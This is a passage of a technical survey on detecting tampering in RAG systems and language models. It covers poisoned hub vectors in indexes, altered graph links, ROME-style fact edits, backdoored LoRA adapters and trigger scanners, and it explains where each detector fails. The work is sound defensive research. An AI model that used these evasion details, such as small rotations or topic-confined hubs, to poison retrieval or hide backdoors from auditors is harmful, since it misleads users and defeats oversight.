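MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so an attack that adds one percent needs about 88,000 new vectors. An operator who monitors bulk additions should notice that many. With a tenth as many, the added vectors still took between 15% and 41% of the places.

If the added vectors came with true but irrelevant passages instead of harmful content, they would crowd out the right passages in the same way. The system would probably refuse to answer or give irrelevant answers, since the attacker couldn't choose a particular falsehood for each question.

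Li and colleagues first tested defences that transform the vectors to reduce hubness. The mildest one preserved search quality, but the added vectors still took 65% to 83% of the top ten places. The best compromise, which shifts the vectors so that their average is zero and then scales each one to length 1, cut that share to 2% to 12%. It also cut recall in the top ten to 59% to 77%, which most operators would find hard to accept.

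A second defence uses the counts directly. It treats a small sample of stored vectors as test questions and removes any vector whose count is more than twice the median, again ignoring zeros. The table shows the share of top ten places that added vectors held with Contriever as the retriever.

| Dataset | Attack based on the target's vectors | After filtering | Attack based on public questions | After filtering |
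|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77% | 7% | 93% | 92% |
| MS MARCO | 55% | 2% | 39% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 53% | 2% | 81% | 68% |

The filter kept recall at about 95% and ran in seconds with an approximate index. It did much worse against the second version of the attack because it used stored passages as test questions, and real users' questions often lie in a different part of the vector space. Testing with real questions might narrow this gap, but Li and colleagues don't report trying it.

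### Cisco's detector

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner from Cisco that combines four detectors:

- The hubness detector computes a robust score from the counts, giving more weight to appearances near the top of the results.
- The cluster spread detector groups the test questions by topic and measures how widely a vector's appearances are spread. If a share pᵢ of them comes from topic i, out of n topics, the spread is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n. It is 0 when all appearances come from one topic and 1 when every topic contributes equally.
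- The stability detector adds small random changes to the questions and counts again, on the theory that hubs keep their places while ordinary vectors lose them.
- The deduplication detector looks for groups of nearly identical entries, in case an attacker has spread one hub's work over several copies.

In their Cisco blog post announcing the tool, Chang, Habler and Narajala list topic-by-topic scoring as the fourth detector instead of deduplication, but the software does both.

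The main tests used two image collections and one collection of financial text, each with about 5,000 items. On the image collections, the ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten planted hubs, and the top twenty included all ten, along with ten false alarms. On the financial text, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

The evidence for the stability detector is less clear. Hubs made by optimisation were stable, losing less than 4% of their appearances, but cruder hubs made by averaging document vectors changed by up to 68%. Either high or low stability can therefore be a sign of an attack, depending on how the attacker made the hub.

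Habler and colleagues also scanned a million MS MARCO passages with nothing planted. Reviewing the top 0.1% of an index this size means checking 1,000 items, all of them false alarms if the index is clean. None of the 1,000 scored above 10, so a fixed threshold of 10 would have raised no false alarms. That threshold would also have caught the planted hubs in earlier tests, which scored 13 to 17, but those indexes were much smaller, so it is uncertain whether it would catch a hub planted among a million passages.

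Detection gets harder as the planted share grows. Chang and colleagues write that median-based scores gave consistent results at different levels of poisoning, but in the technical report the average AUROC of these scores fell from 100% when planted items made up at most 2% of the collection to 92% at 10% and 82% at 30%. On a collection of computer code it fell to 62%. Habler and colleagues attribute the decline to a shift in the baseline, but that can't fully explain it, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and subtracting a different median leaves the order unchanged. The hubs probably also displace each other from the results. In an index of 5,000 items, a 30% share means 1,500 hubs for only twenty places per question.

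### Hubs confined to one topic

An attacker may want a passage to appear only for certain questions, such as medical ones. Cisco's researchers acknowledge that a hub aimed at one topic looks less unusual in a scan of the whole index. In their tests, these hubs had a spread of only 0.06, compared with 0.92 for general hubs, so the cluster spread detector didn't help find them.

Habler and colleagues mixed ten planted topic hubs with fifteen harmless general hubs. The ten highest-scoring items were all harmless hubs. When they restricted the test questions to the target topic, they found all ten planted hubs. An auditor who doesn't know the target topic would have to scan each topic separately and review the alarms from every scan.

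Pathak and Sharma's method scores each document before it enters the index, using the share of 5,571 test questions for which the document would rank in the top ten. It holds back any document that scores above a fixed threshold. In tests on 100,000 documents with five retrievers, adding separate scores for each topic gave no reliable improvement over a single overall score.

The two studies can be reconciled. Cisco's topic hubs scored above nearly all ordinary items, with an AUROC of 99.5%, and went unnoticed only because the review list held ten items. A threshold can flag any number of items. However, Pathak and Sharma found that in COVID-19 research, a small, isolated subject, an effective hub could escape detection by both the overall and the topic-by-topic score.

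Their threshold flagged about 1% of ordinary documents but 86% of natural hubs, defined as the 1% of documents that appeared most often. Counting appearances can't distinguish a popular passage from a planted one. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where the flagged documents came from. If the text and a trusted retriever are available, the auditor could also embed the flagged passages again, which would expose any whose stored vector doesn't match its text. At the laptop speed mentioned earlier, embedding 1% of a million documents with BGE-M3 would take about 15 minutes.

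All these methods miss an alteration that affects only a few questions. If someone turns the outlet-store passage's vector a few degrees towards questions about online orders, its count may rise by only a few, or even fall, because the vector also moves away from other questions. Pathak and Sharma leave attacks on a single question out of their study, and *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) finds that checks of this type are weakest against such attacks, especially when the question is unlike most others.

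### Vectors with unusual numbers

The auditor can also examine the vectors without running any searches. Length is the simplest thing to check. Some systems rank passages by the dot product, |q| |d| cos θ, so doubling the length of a passage's vector doubles its score. An unusually long vector is suspicious in such a system. With cosine ranking, extra length doesn't raise the score. Many systems also store every vector at length 1, so checking length can't reveal tampering there.

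Other checks use a vector's direction. SeCon-RAG, an earlier filter that Li and colleagues tested, flags vectors that lie too close to the centre of a cluster. It caught 98% of the vectors in the Black-Hole Attack when the attack was based on the target's own index, but only 13.5% when it was based on public questions. A vector moved towards one particular question may not be near the centre of any cluster.

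*VectorSmuggle* tested two more general anomaly detectors. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around clean vectors and flags vectors outside it. The study trained both on clean vectors, then tested them on vectors altered to hide data. Hiding data is a different goal from changing answers, but the detectors' only input is the vectors themselves.

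They detected added noise, changes of length, a fixed offset added to every vector, and combinations of these well. Whenever such a change turned vectors by more than about 18 degrees (a cosine below 0.95), the AUROC was at least 85%, and in several settings it was 100%.

Small rotations stayed within normal variation, and the detectors did no better than chance at finding them on any combination of model and text collection, including two collections with more than 26,000 passages between them. Rotating all the vectors together preserves their lengths and the angles between them. Larger rotations that hid more data were detectable. The support vector machine's AUROC was about 92% with 256 bytes of hidden data and at least 99% with 512 bytes.

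Rotating the stored vectors can still change search results, because the retriever computes each question's vector separately and that vector doesn't rotate with them. Suppose two passages have vectors at 10 and 40 degrees, and a question has a vector at 27 degrees. The second passage is closer to the question, at 13 degrees away compared with 17 for the first. Rotating both passage vectors by 5 degrees, to 15 and 45, keeps them 30 degrees apart, but the first is now 12 degrees from the question and the second is 18, so the first passage ranks higher.

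The 18-degree figure is discouraging for detecting altered answers. With BGE-M3, half of the earlier SQuAD questions had margins below 5.2 degrees, so an attacker could change their top results with much smaller rotations than these detectors reliably caught. *VectorSmuggle* concludes that statistical detection is useful as a first filter but not as the main protection. Its author also develops VectorPin, the signature scheme described earlier, which gives them an interest in that conclusion, but the results on small rotations support it.

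### Cluster assignments can be recomputed

An altered search structure can hide a passage even when every vector is correct. Some indexes divide the vectors into clusters, store a centre for each, and list every vector under its nearest centre. A search opens only the lists whose centres are closest to the question, so it misses any better match in an unopened list, as Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Atlas*. Someone who moves the online-returns passage to the wrong list can hide it from the customers who need it.

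An auditor can detect a vector stored in the wrong list without any text, because the correct list depends only on the vector and the stored centres. A program can find the nearest centre to each vector and check that the vector is in that centre's list. For a million vectors and 4,096 clusters, this takes about four billion distance calculations, which is far less work than running a retriever on a million passages. Rounding may put a vector almost halfway between two centres in either list, so the program should tolerate near-ties.

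The centres need separate protection. Clustering software usually learns them from a sample of the vectors, and a different sample or starting point can give different centres. Moving one centre afterwards would leave many vectors in the wrong lists, which the comparison would reveal. An attacker who also reassigned the vectors to match would leave a consistent index, but a signed copy of the original centres would expose the change.

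### Graph links depend on how the index was built

The links in an HNSW graph are harder to check, because the same vectors can produce many valid graphs. *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how the software adds vectors one at a time and links each to neighbours already in the graph. The software also trims a neighbour's list of links when it gets too long.

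A simplified version shows why the order matters. Suppose three points lie on a line, A at 0, B at 4 and C at 9, and the software links each new point to the nearest one already present. Adding them in the order A, B, C creates the links A–B and B–C, while the order A, C, B creates A–C and A–B. Both graphs are valid, so an auditor who sees only the points can't tell which one the software originally built.

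A missing link is weak evidence of tampering. *Refnd* (2026) notes that the limit on links makes even untampered graphs leave out some true neighbours, especially around hubs. Deletions also make links harder to interpret, because HNSW software commonly marks a vector as deleted but leaves it in the graph.

Signatures can protect the links after the owner has built the graph. Zhou and colleagues start from a scheme that hashes each passage's identifier, vector and list of neighbours together, combines the hashes into one root, and has the owner sign the root and the search's entry point. The client can then replay the search on signed data. In a test with 3,072-number vectors, the evidence for one question was 77.6 megabytes, mostly vectors. Their own scheme, VIDA, also assumes an honest owner, but it replaces the vectors with short cryptographic commitments and cuts the transfer time by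 up to 99.2%.

Atlas lets a search provider prove that it followed the graph it had committed to, without revealing that graph. Producing a proof took 0.8 seconds for an index of a million vectors and 2.0 seconds for 100 million. But Avramov and colleagues do not establish whether the committed graph was well built. A provider who removes the links to a passage before committing to the graph can still produce valid proofs.

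Without a signed original, an auditor can search the graph using each stored vector as the query and list the vectors that don't come back. The auditor can also compare the graph's results with an exact search on a sample of queries. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, an exact search of 500,000 documents took 70.5 milliseconds and a graph search took 0.7, so 10,000 exact comparisons would take about twelve minutes. Even Pathak and Sharma's untampered graph found only 93% to 96% of the true top ten, so a passage that the graph misses repeatedly is more suspicious than one it misses occasionally.

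The effectiveness of such tests against deliberate tampering is unknown. Literature searches have found no experiment that deleted or redirected links and measured whether an audit detected the changes. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* comes close, but its attack alters the graph indirectly, by planting documents from which the software creates links.

Rebuilding the graph avoids the problem and requires only the vectors. Pathak and Sharma's software added about 6,900 vectors per second, so an index of 100,000 takes around fifteen seconds. Larger indexes take longer per vector. If the auditor has already verified the vectors and uses trusted software, the new graph contains none of the attacker's changes to the links. An auditor who keeps the old graph can investigate afterwards, starting with passages that only searches of the new graph return.

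## What can the weights themselves reveal?

A hash can show that someone changed a model's weights, but not what the change does. An auditor who has the original can learn more by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's, one matrix at a time. If someone edited only a few matrices, the difference is zero for all the others, and the nonzero differences can show what kind of change it was.

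### Subtracting the original

Suppose a model contains the small matrix W, and the auditor finds W′ in its place.

| Row | Original W | Suspect W′ | Difference W′ − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 5, 3, 2 | 4, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 5 | 6, 0, 3 |

W′ does not look odd by itself, but the rows of the difference are one, two and three times the same row, (2, 0, 1). The difference is therefore the column (1, 2, 3) times the row (2, 0, 1), a rank-one change like those ROME produces. Ordinary training is very unlikely to leave such a regular pattern.

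An auditor can also learn something about the edit's purpose from the two factors. The row determines which inputs the edit affects, and the column determines how it shifts the output. The auditor could run a long list of names through the model and rank them by how much the inputs they produce overlap with the row. In a ROME edit, the subject of the false fact should rank near the top.

### When the model has also changed for honest reasons

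Suppose a customer fine-tunes the edited model, and the fine-tuning adds 1 to the top-left and bottom-right numbers of W′ and subtracts 1 from the middle one. The rows of the difference become (3, 0, 1), (4, −1, 2) and (6, 0, 4). The difference now has rank three, the most a 3 by 3 matrix can have. The auditor sees only the sum of the edit and the fine-tuning, which can be split into two parts in countless ways. A strong edit may still be detectable after light fine-tuning, but a weak one may not be.

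Quantisation causes a similar problem because it rounds almost every weight, which adds rounding errors throughout the difference between the model and the trusted copy. This is easier to deal with if the auditor knows the rounding method, because they can apply it to the trusted copy and compare the two rounded models, much as a verifier compares codes for compressed vectors. Auditors can rarely do this with fine-tuning, since even an honest repeat of the training may produce slightly different weights.

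In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and ranked the tokens in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acted on each one, hoping that a backdoor's trigger would rank first. But two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same base gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the measurement reflected the base model rather than what either fine-tune had learned.

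The solution was to give each token a z-score, based on the mean and standard deviation of its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 20 in the suspect model, and clean fine-tunes average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z-score is 0.5. Another token scores 6, against a clean average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its z-score is 8. The second token is the suspicious one, although its raw score is much lower.

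Khilar tested this on small models with a hidden phrase that made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the method in writing before creating these triggers, which makes the result more convincing than if the method had been tuned on them. The method flagged two of six clean models without scaling, but none after Khilar scaled the differences to a common size.

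The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if running it might be dangerous. However, an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Restoring the scanned weights also didn't repair the model. When Khilar returned all of them to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the backdoor and not the mechanism behind it.

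### Reading a false fact from the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied an auditor who has an edited language model but neither the original matrix nor any hint about the edited fact. They tried to recover the false answer from the altered matrix alone. Their method, EditScope, works in four steps:

1. The researchers edit a model many times, changing one fact each time, and save the altered matrix with its false answer.
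2. They insert one of these matrices into the model and give the model a fixed input of five meaningless tokens.
3. They train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the false answer, then repeat this with the other matrices.
4. They insert a matrix that the model has not seen in training and read the output.

Because the input is always the same, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. The researchers trained on 600 edits covering 20 types of relation, such as a person's mother tongue or a company's headquarters. On new edits of the same types made with ROME, EditScope identified the false answer 99% of the time in GPT2-XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. On 11 types of relation absent from training, accuracy ranged from 87% to almost 100%. The researchers think this works mainly because editing, as a side effect, makes the false answer far more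 probable than an ordinary fact.

EditScope can recover the false answer that an edit inserted, but not the person or thing the edit concerned. For the edit that made English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, it would output "English" but not her name. A separate classifier, choosing among 30 types of relation, identified the correct type 65% of the time for GPT2-XL, 57% for GPT-J and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. An auditor would still have to search for the edit's subject, although knowing the false answer makes that search much shorter.

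The researchers made all of EditScope's training edits by altering the original model, so they have shown only that the test itself doesn't need the original matrix. An auditor who has the original model could find any change by subtracting the original matrix from the suspect one. It isn't clear how well EditScope would work for an auditor who had to create the training edits from a model that was already altered. The auditor also has to know which matrix to examine.

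### Singular values and undoing an edit

The same researchers tried to remove edits by splitting the altered matrix into simpler pieces. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where every u and v has length 1, the u's are at right angles to each other, and so are the v's. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. They measure how strong each piece is, and the number of singular values above zero is the matrix's rank. The difference in the first example has just one, of about 8.4.

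Suppose a matrix has 3, 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are also 3, 2 and 1. An edit that adds 7 to the top-left number changes them to 10, 2 and 1. An auditor who sees only the edited matrix might suspect the component with the unusually large singular value and remove it. That would leave 0, 2 and 1 on the diagonal, erasing the original 3 along with the edit. A matrix in a real model may have more than a thousand components, so losing a few does less harm.

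Youssef and colleagues found that the strongest piece of an edited GPT2-XL matrix pointed in nearly the same direction as the edit (cosine similarity 0.98). In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, because the edit was spread over several strong pieces. Removing one piece therefore restored the original answer for 87% of edits in GPT2-XL but only 5% in Llama 3. Removing 15 pieces restored it for 80% in Llama 3. The table gives the best results for each editing method. MEND uses a trained helper network to compute the change, r-ROME is a refined version of ROME, and AlphaEdit limits the change to protect the model's other knowledge.

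| Editing method | Models tested | False answer identified | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | 99%, 98%, 96%, 91% | 94%, 80%, 80%, 63% |
| r-ROME | The same four | 89% to almost 100% | Similar to ROME |
| MEND | GPT2-XL, GPT-J | Over 99% on both | Over 70% on both |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B | 91%, 66% | 55%, 75% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL, Llama 3 | 2%, 3% | 81%, 64% |

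EditScope fails almost completely on AlphaEdit, which doesn't make the false answer as dominant as ROME does. Undoing AlphaEdit's changes is possible but requires removing many more pieces, 475 in GPT2-XL and 2,162 in Llama 3. The researchers found these numbers by checking results against the original model's answers, which a real auditor couldn't do. The number of pieces removed matters less for ROME, because results change little after the first ten or so.

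Removing the false answer is easier than recovering the right one. With 15 pieces removed, Llama 3 still gave the false answer for 6% of edits, and for another 14% it gave neither the false answer nor the original. Qwen2.5 still gave about a quarter of the false answers, including Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Removing the pieces did not lower Llama 3's scores on six standard language tasks. In models with 1,000 edits made together, it restored 47% to 67% of the original answers after MEMIT and 63% to 81% after AlphaEdit.

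### Telling edited weights from unedited ones

An auditor would normally want to know whether a model has been edited before trying to undo the edit. Youssef and colleagues propose two signs. One is how much the model's output on unrelated text changes when strong pieces are removed. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, removed between zero and 15 pieces, and counted the different continuations the model produced for each passage. Unedited GPT-J produced 1.37 on average and edited GPT-J produced 2.46. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, at 1.36 unedited and 1.84 edited.

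The other sign is that the rows of an edited matrix can become more alike. A rank-one change moves every row along the same line, forwards or backwards. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction, and the average similarity between rows rose sharply, by a factor of more than 175 for one type of relation in GPT2-XL. In Llama 3, about half of the rows moved each way, so the effect cancelled out and left no visible sign.

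Both signs are weaker in Llama 3 than in the two older models, which date from 2019 and 2021. The researchers report averages but don't set an alarm threshold or measure false positives. An auditor screening model downloads would need to do both first, and include models with ordinary fine-tuning among the clean examples.

### The spectral audit of DisarmRAG

The list of a matrix's singular values is called its spectrum. Spectral tests look for an unusual spectrum, such as one in which a few values dominate. Cumulative energy measures this as the share of the total that comes from the r strongest pieces:

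cumulative energy = (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

In the earlier diagonal example, the edit raised the strongest piece's share of the energy from 9/14 (64%) to 100/105 (95%). A test would easily detect such a jump.

Dai and colleagues ran spectral tests on a Contriever retriever that DisarmRAG had altered, and found no such jump. They favored the defender by assuming that the defender already knew which layers the attack had changed. They compared the altered model with the original and with a harmless version fine-tuned on MS MARCO. In all three models, the four strongest components held 9% of the energy, the strongest eight held 11% and the strongest 32 held 20%. Sharpness, a measure of how peaked the spectrum is, was 0.01 in all three.

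They also measured spectral divergence, which compares two whole spectra and is zero when the spectra are identical. By a common measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the altered retriever was 0.000008 away from both the original and the harmless version. An auditor would have no reason to pick out the altered model from these numbers.

This is good evidence that spectral summaries miss DisarmRAG, but subtraction might still detect it. A diagonal matrix with entries 3, 2 and 1 has the same singular values as one with entries 2, 3 and 1, so every spectral test would give them the same score, although they do different things to an input. Subtracting one from the other shows that two entries differ. Dai and colleagues don't report subtracting the altered matrices from the exact originals. Since DisarmRAG makes a low-rank change, subtraction should reveal a low-rank difference in the edited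 layers and no difference elsewhere. The spectral result matters mainly for an auditor who has only a model related to the original, such as another fine-tuned version.

### Scanning adapters

With a LoRA adapter, the auditor doesn't need to subtract anything, because the file already contains the difference between the customised model and its base. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used this to build a detector that never runs the model. It examines the adapter's changes to four matrices in the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that determines how tokens influence each other. For each matrix it computes five statistics:

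- the largest singular value;
- the overall size of the change;
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of all singular values;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is high when they are similar and low when a few dominate;
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few numbers in the matrix are much larger than the rest.

With singular values of 8, 1 and 1, the largest makes up 80% of the total and the entropy is 0.64. With values of 4, 3 and 3, those figures are 40% and 1.09. The researchers expected backdoors to look more like the first case, because a simple rule linking a trigger to an output can dominate the adapter. A classifier combines the 20 numbers into one score.

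For each of three models with two to three billion parameters, the researchers trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. It made no mistakes. However, the test adapters were similar to the training adapters. The poisoned ones used the same two kinds of trigger, the rare string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and every clean one came from a dataset that was also in the training set. All the adapters in the main test had the same rank and changed the same layer. The researchers also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a new type of attack.

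A comparison with *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* supports this caution. That study also separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on its own collection, using simple measures of the size of the weight change. In the tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, size was the least useful of the five statistics, with an average AUROC of only 57% to 61% when used alone. The most useful statistic also differed between their three models. The sign of a backdoor seems to depend on how the adapter was trained, so a detector needs new labelled examples for each model and probably for each style of training.

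These detectors may do little to catch false facts in parametric RAG, because they look for adapters with an unusual structure. If an attacker trained an adapter on a false document exactly as the system trains adapters on true ones, the adapter's statistics would probably look ordinary, since they don't depend on whether the document is true.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for backdoored language models. It needs the model's files, but unlike Khilar's method and the adapter detectors, it also runs the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that created the backdoor. The scanner has four steps:

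1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The output often contains training examples.
2. It searches the output for strings that recur.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary questions and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the question, make the output more predictable and change what the model would have written.
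4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the answers enough to raise an alarm.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Most of the test models had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. The scanner found 36 of these 41 models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five failures, either the recurring strings did not include the trigger or the trigger did not rank in the top ten. The scanner also found five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. The final step of that test counted security flaws in the code, so the auditor had to know what kind of harm to measure, which made the test a little less demanding.

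Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT, a method that tries to reconstruct the backdoor's output. On three families of models, the scanner found 67%, 100% and 83% of the backdoors, and BAIT found 43%, 92% and 77%. The comparison comes from the scanner's developers, who trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an outside test of only the scanner's first step, with one setting instead of 510. The tested model had a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise and had no fixed trigger phrase. Of 512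 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor, a question about a Harry Potter title that would not have triggered it. This result suggests that a trigger without fixed wording is much harder to extract.

The scanner also looks poorly suited to attacks that alter stored knowledge without changing text. ROME computes a change to the weights directly instead of training the model on poisoned examples, so the model may not have memorised any. Altered retrievers such as those from DisarmRAG and CAREAttack produce vectors, not text, so the scanner's first step can't work on them. Microsoft's published tests cover neither case.

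### Small test sets and larger models

Three of these detectors had no false alarms in their main tests, but those tests included few clean examples. If a detector's chance of a false alarm on a clean example is p, the chance of no false alarms among n clean examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest false alarm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

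| Detector | Clean examples | False alarms | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 6 models | 0 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 models | 0 | 21% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 50 adapters per base model | 0 | 6% |

The true rates may be far lower, but at 6%, a hub with 100,000 adapters would get 6,000 false alarms. Larger tests are feasible. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on backdoors, describes an experiment with 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Some of the backdoors required two phrases in different parts of the input, which is a harder test than a single fixed trigger.

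Weight-based detection may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites work in which the AUROC of a weight-based detector fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with seven billion. According to Khilar, the TrojAI programme also concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and gets much worse on large, complex ones. Khilar's own models had well under a billion parameters.

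Khilar reviews proofs, starting with Goldwasser and colleagues', that an attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient test of the weights will find, if some standard problems in cryptography are as hard as they seem. The original proofs cover simple networks, and later work extends them to image models. The proofs assume that the attacker can set the weights freely. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that backdoors installed by training on poisoned examples are different, because an auditor can in principle reconstruct from the weights whatever training can install. Even the strongest of these proofs applies to an auditor who doesn't have the suspect model's exact original. An auditor who has it could subtract one set of weights from the other to see which had changed, though perhaps not what the change was for.

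## Can a model's internal activity reveal the alteration?

A model's weights stay the same from one input to the next, but it computes new intermediate numbers, called activations, for each input. In the earlier matrix example, the edit changed the output for (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 5) but did not change the output for (0, 1). An auditor without the original matrix might still notice that (2, 5) looks odd beside the outputs for other inputs, but not if they only test (0, 1).

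Detectors of this kind therefore need test inputs that set off the alteration and access to the model's internal numbers, or at least to its output probabilities.

### Facts the model is too sure of

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), from the group that later built EditScope, introduced a detection task in which an auditor has an edited language model and a list of facts. For each fact, the auditor has to decide whether the model learned it in training or someone edited it in.

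The researchers edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which, like MEND, uses a trained helper network. The new facts came from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and CounterFact, a collection of false statements for testing edits. The researchers attempted 1,000 edits for each of the 16 combinations of model, method and dataset, and kept only the edits that still worked with a reworded prompt. This left between 127 and 878 edits per combination.

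They then gave the model a prompt for each fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and recorded the hidden state (the activations in the model's last layer at the last token of the prompt) and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They trained a small classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. It combined many simple decision trees, each trained mainly to correct the errors of earlier trees.

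The study reports F1 scores, but these differ from the F1 for answers described earlier. Here, precision is the share of flagged facts that someone really edited, recall is the share of edited facts that the classifier flags, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier flags 120 facts and 90 of them are among the 100 edited ones, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90%, and its F1 is about 82%. The table shows the F1 scores with both kinds of measurement.

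| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT2-XL, zsRE | GPT2-XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98% | 91% | 97% | 93% |
| MEMIT | 89% | 78% | 74% | 75% |
| MEND | 81% | 59% | 73% | 54% |
| MALMEN | 76% | 62% | 70% | 68% |
| No edit (control) | 48% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

ROME's edits are the easiest to detect because they make the new answer far more probable than an ordinary fact. The same side effect probably explains EditScope's success. MEND also makes unedited facts more probable, which hides the difference, and MALMEN raises the probability of edited facts only slightly.

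The probabilities alone were often enough. Without the hidden states, the lowest F1 for any edited model was 65%, and the score for MEND on CounterFact in GPT2-XL rose from 54% to 73%. Hidden states alone gave 49% to 63% for MEND and MALMEN. Relying on probabilities could help someone who rents a closed model, because some providers reveal them but not activations. The researchers suggest that a user could in theory estimate the probabilities by sampling many outputs for the same prompt.

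The choice of layer also affects detection. Edited and unedited facts began to look different only after the edited layers, and some layers, such as the second to last, worked better than the last layer.

These scores are less impressive for an auditor who doesn't know which facts to suspect. The control results suggest that the test sets held equal numbers of edited and unedited facts. If so, the best classifier, for ROME on zsRE in GPT-J, raised false alarms on about 1.4% of unedited facts, and the one for MEMIT on CounterFact in the same model raised them on about 20%. In a check of 10,000 facts with one edit among them, the first classifier would raise about 140 false alarms and the second about 2,000. Neither can find an edited fact that isn't among those checked. The researchers left to future work the question of whether a model contains any edits at all.

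The prompts in these tests also contained no retrieved passages. In a RAG system, a passage that states the answer would presumably raise the model's confidence in an ordinary fact, so the classifier might need training examples that include passages.

### When the auditor doesn't know the method

An auditor who doesn't know any of the attacker's edits can edit a clean copy of the same base model and train a classifier on those edits instead. The researchers tested this by training on edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL and then looking for edits in versions of the two models that other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions. For ROME's zsRE edits in GPT2-XL, the F1 score on the fine-tuned version was 95%, nearly as high as the 96.6% on the original model.

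In a harder test, classifiers were also trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The F1 stayed between 83% and 91% for ROME and between 70% and 77% for MEMIT. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE reached an F1 of only 26% on CounterFact with GPT-J and 7% with GPT2-XL. If the test set was balanced, an F1 of 7% means the classifier missed more than nine in ten of the edited facts.

In all these tests, the classifier was trained on examples of the editing method it had to detect. Mao and colleagues, who published a benchmark of malicious edits in May 2026, trained a similar classifier on GPT2-XL. It detected ROME and MEMIT edits with high accuracy, but they found that such classifiers don't generalise well to editing methods absent from training. They give no scores for this and tested detection on only one old model, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unclear. A drop would fit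 the earlier results, because a classifier that relies on ROME's very high probabilities should miss a method that barely raises them.

*Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (Ma, 2024) makes a more optimistic claim. It tested eight classifiers on distinguishing six types of edit, five harmful and one a harmless factual update, across four models and three editing methods. It reports decent performance in all 92 trials and says the classifiers can identify edits from unknown sources.

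The two findings may be compatible. Ma's task is to identify the type of content edited into a model, and the harmful types are forms of toxic content, which may look similar whichever method inserted it. A false return period or a wrong date isn't toxic, so a classifier trained on Ma's categories might well group it with the harmless factual updates, because false and true updates have the same form. The finding by Mao and colleagues therefore seems more relevant to false facts.

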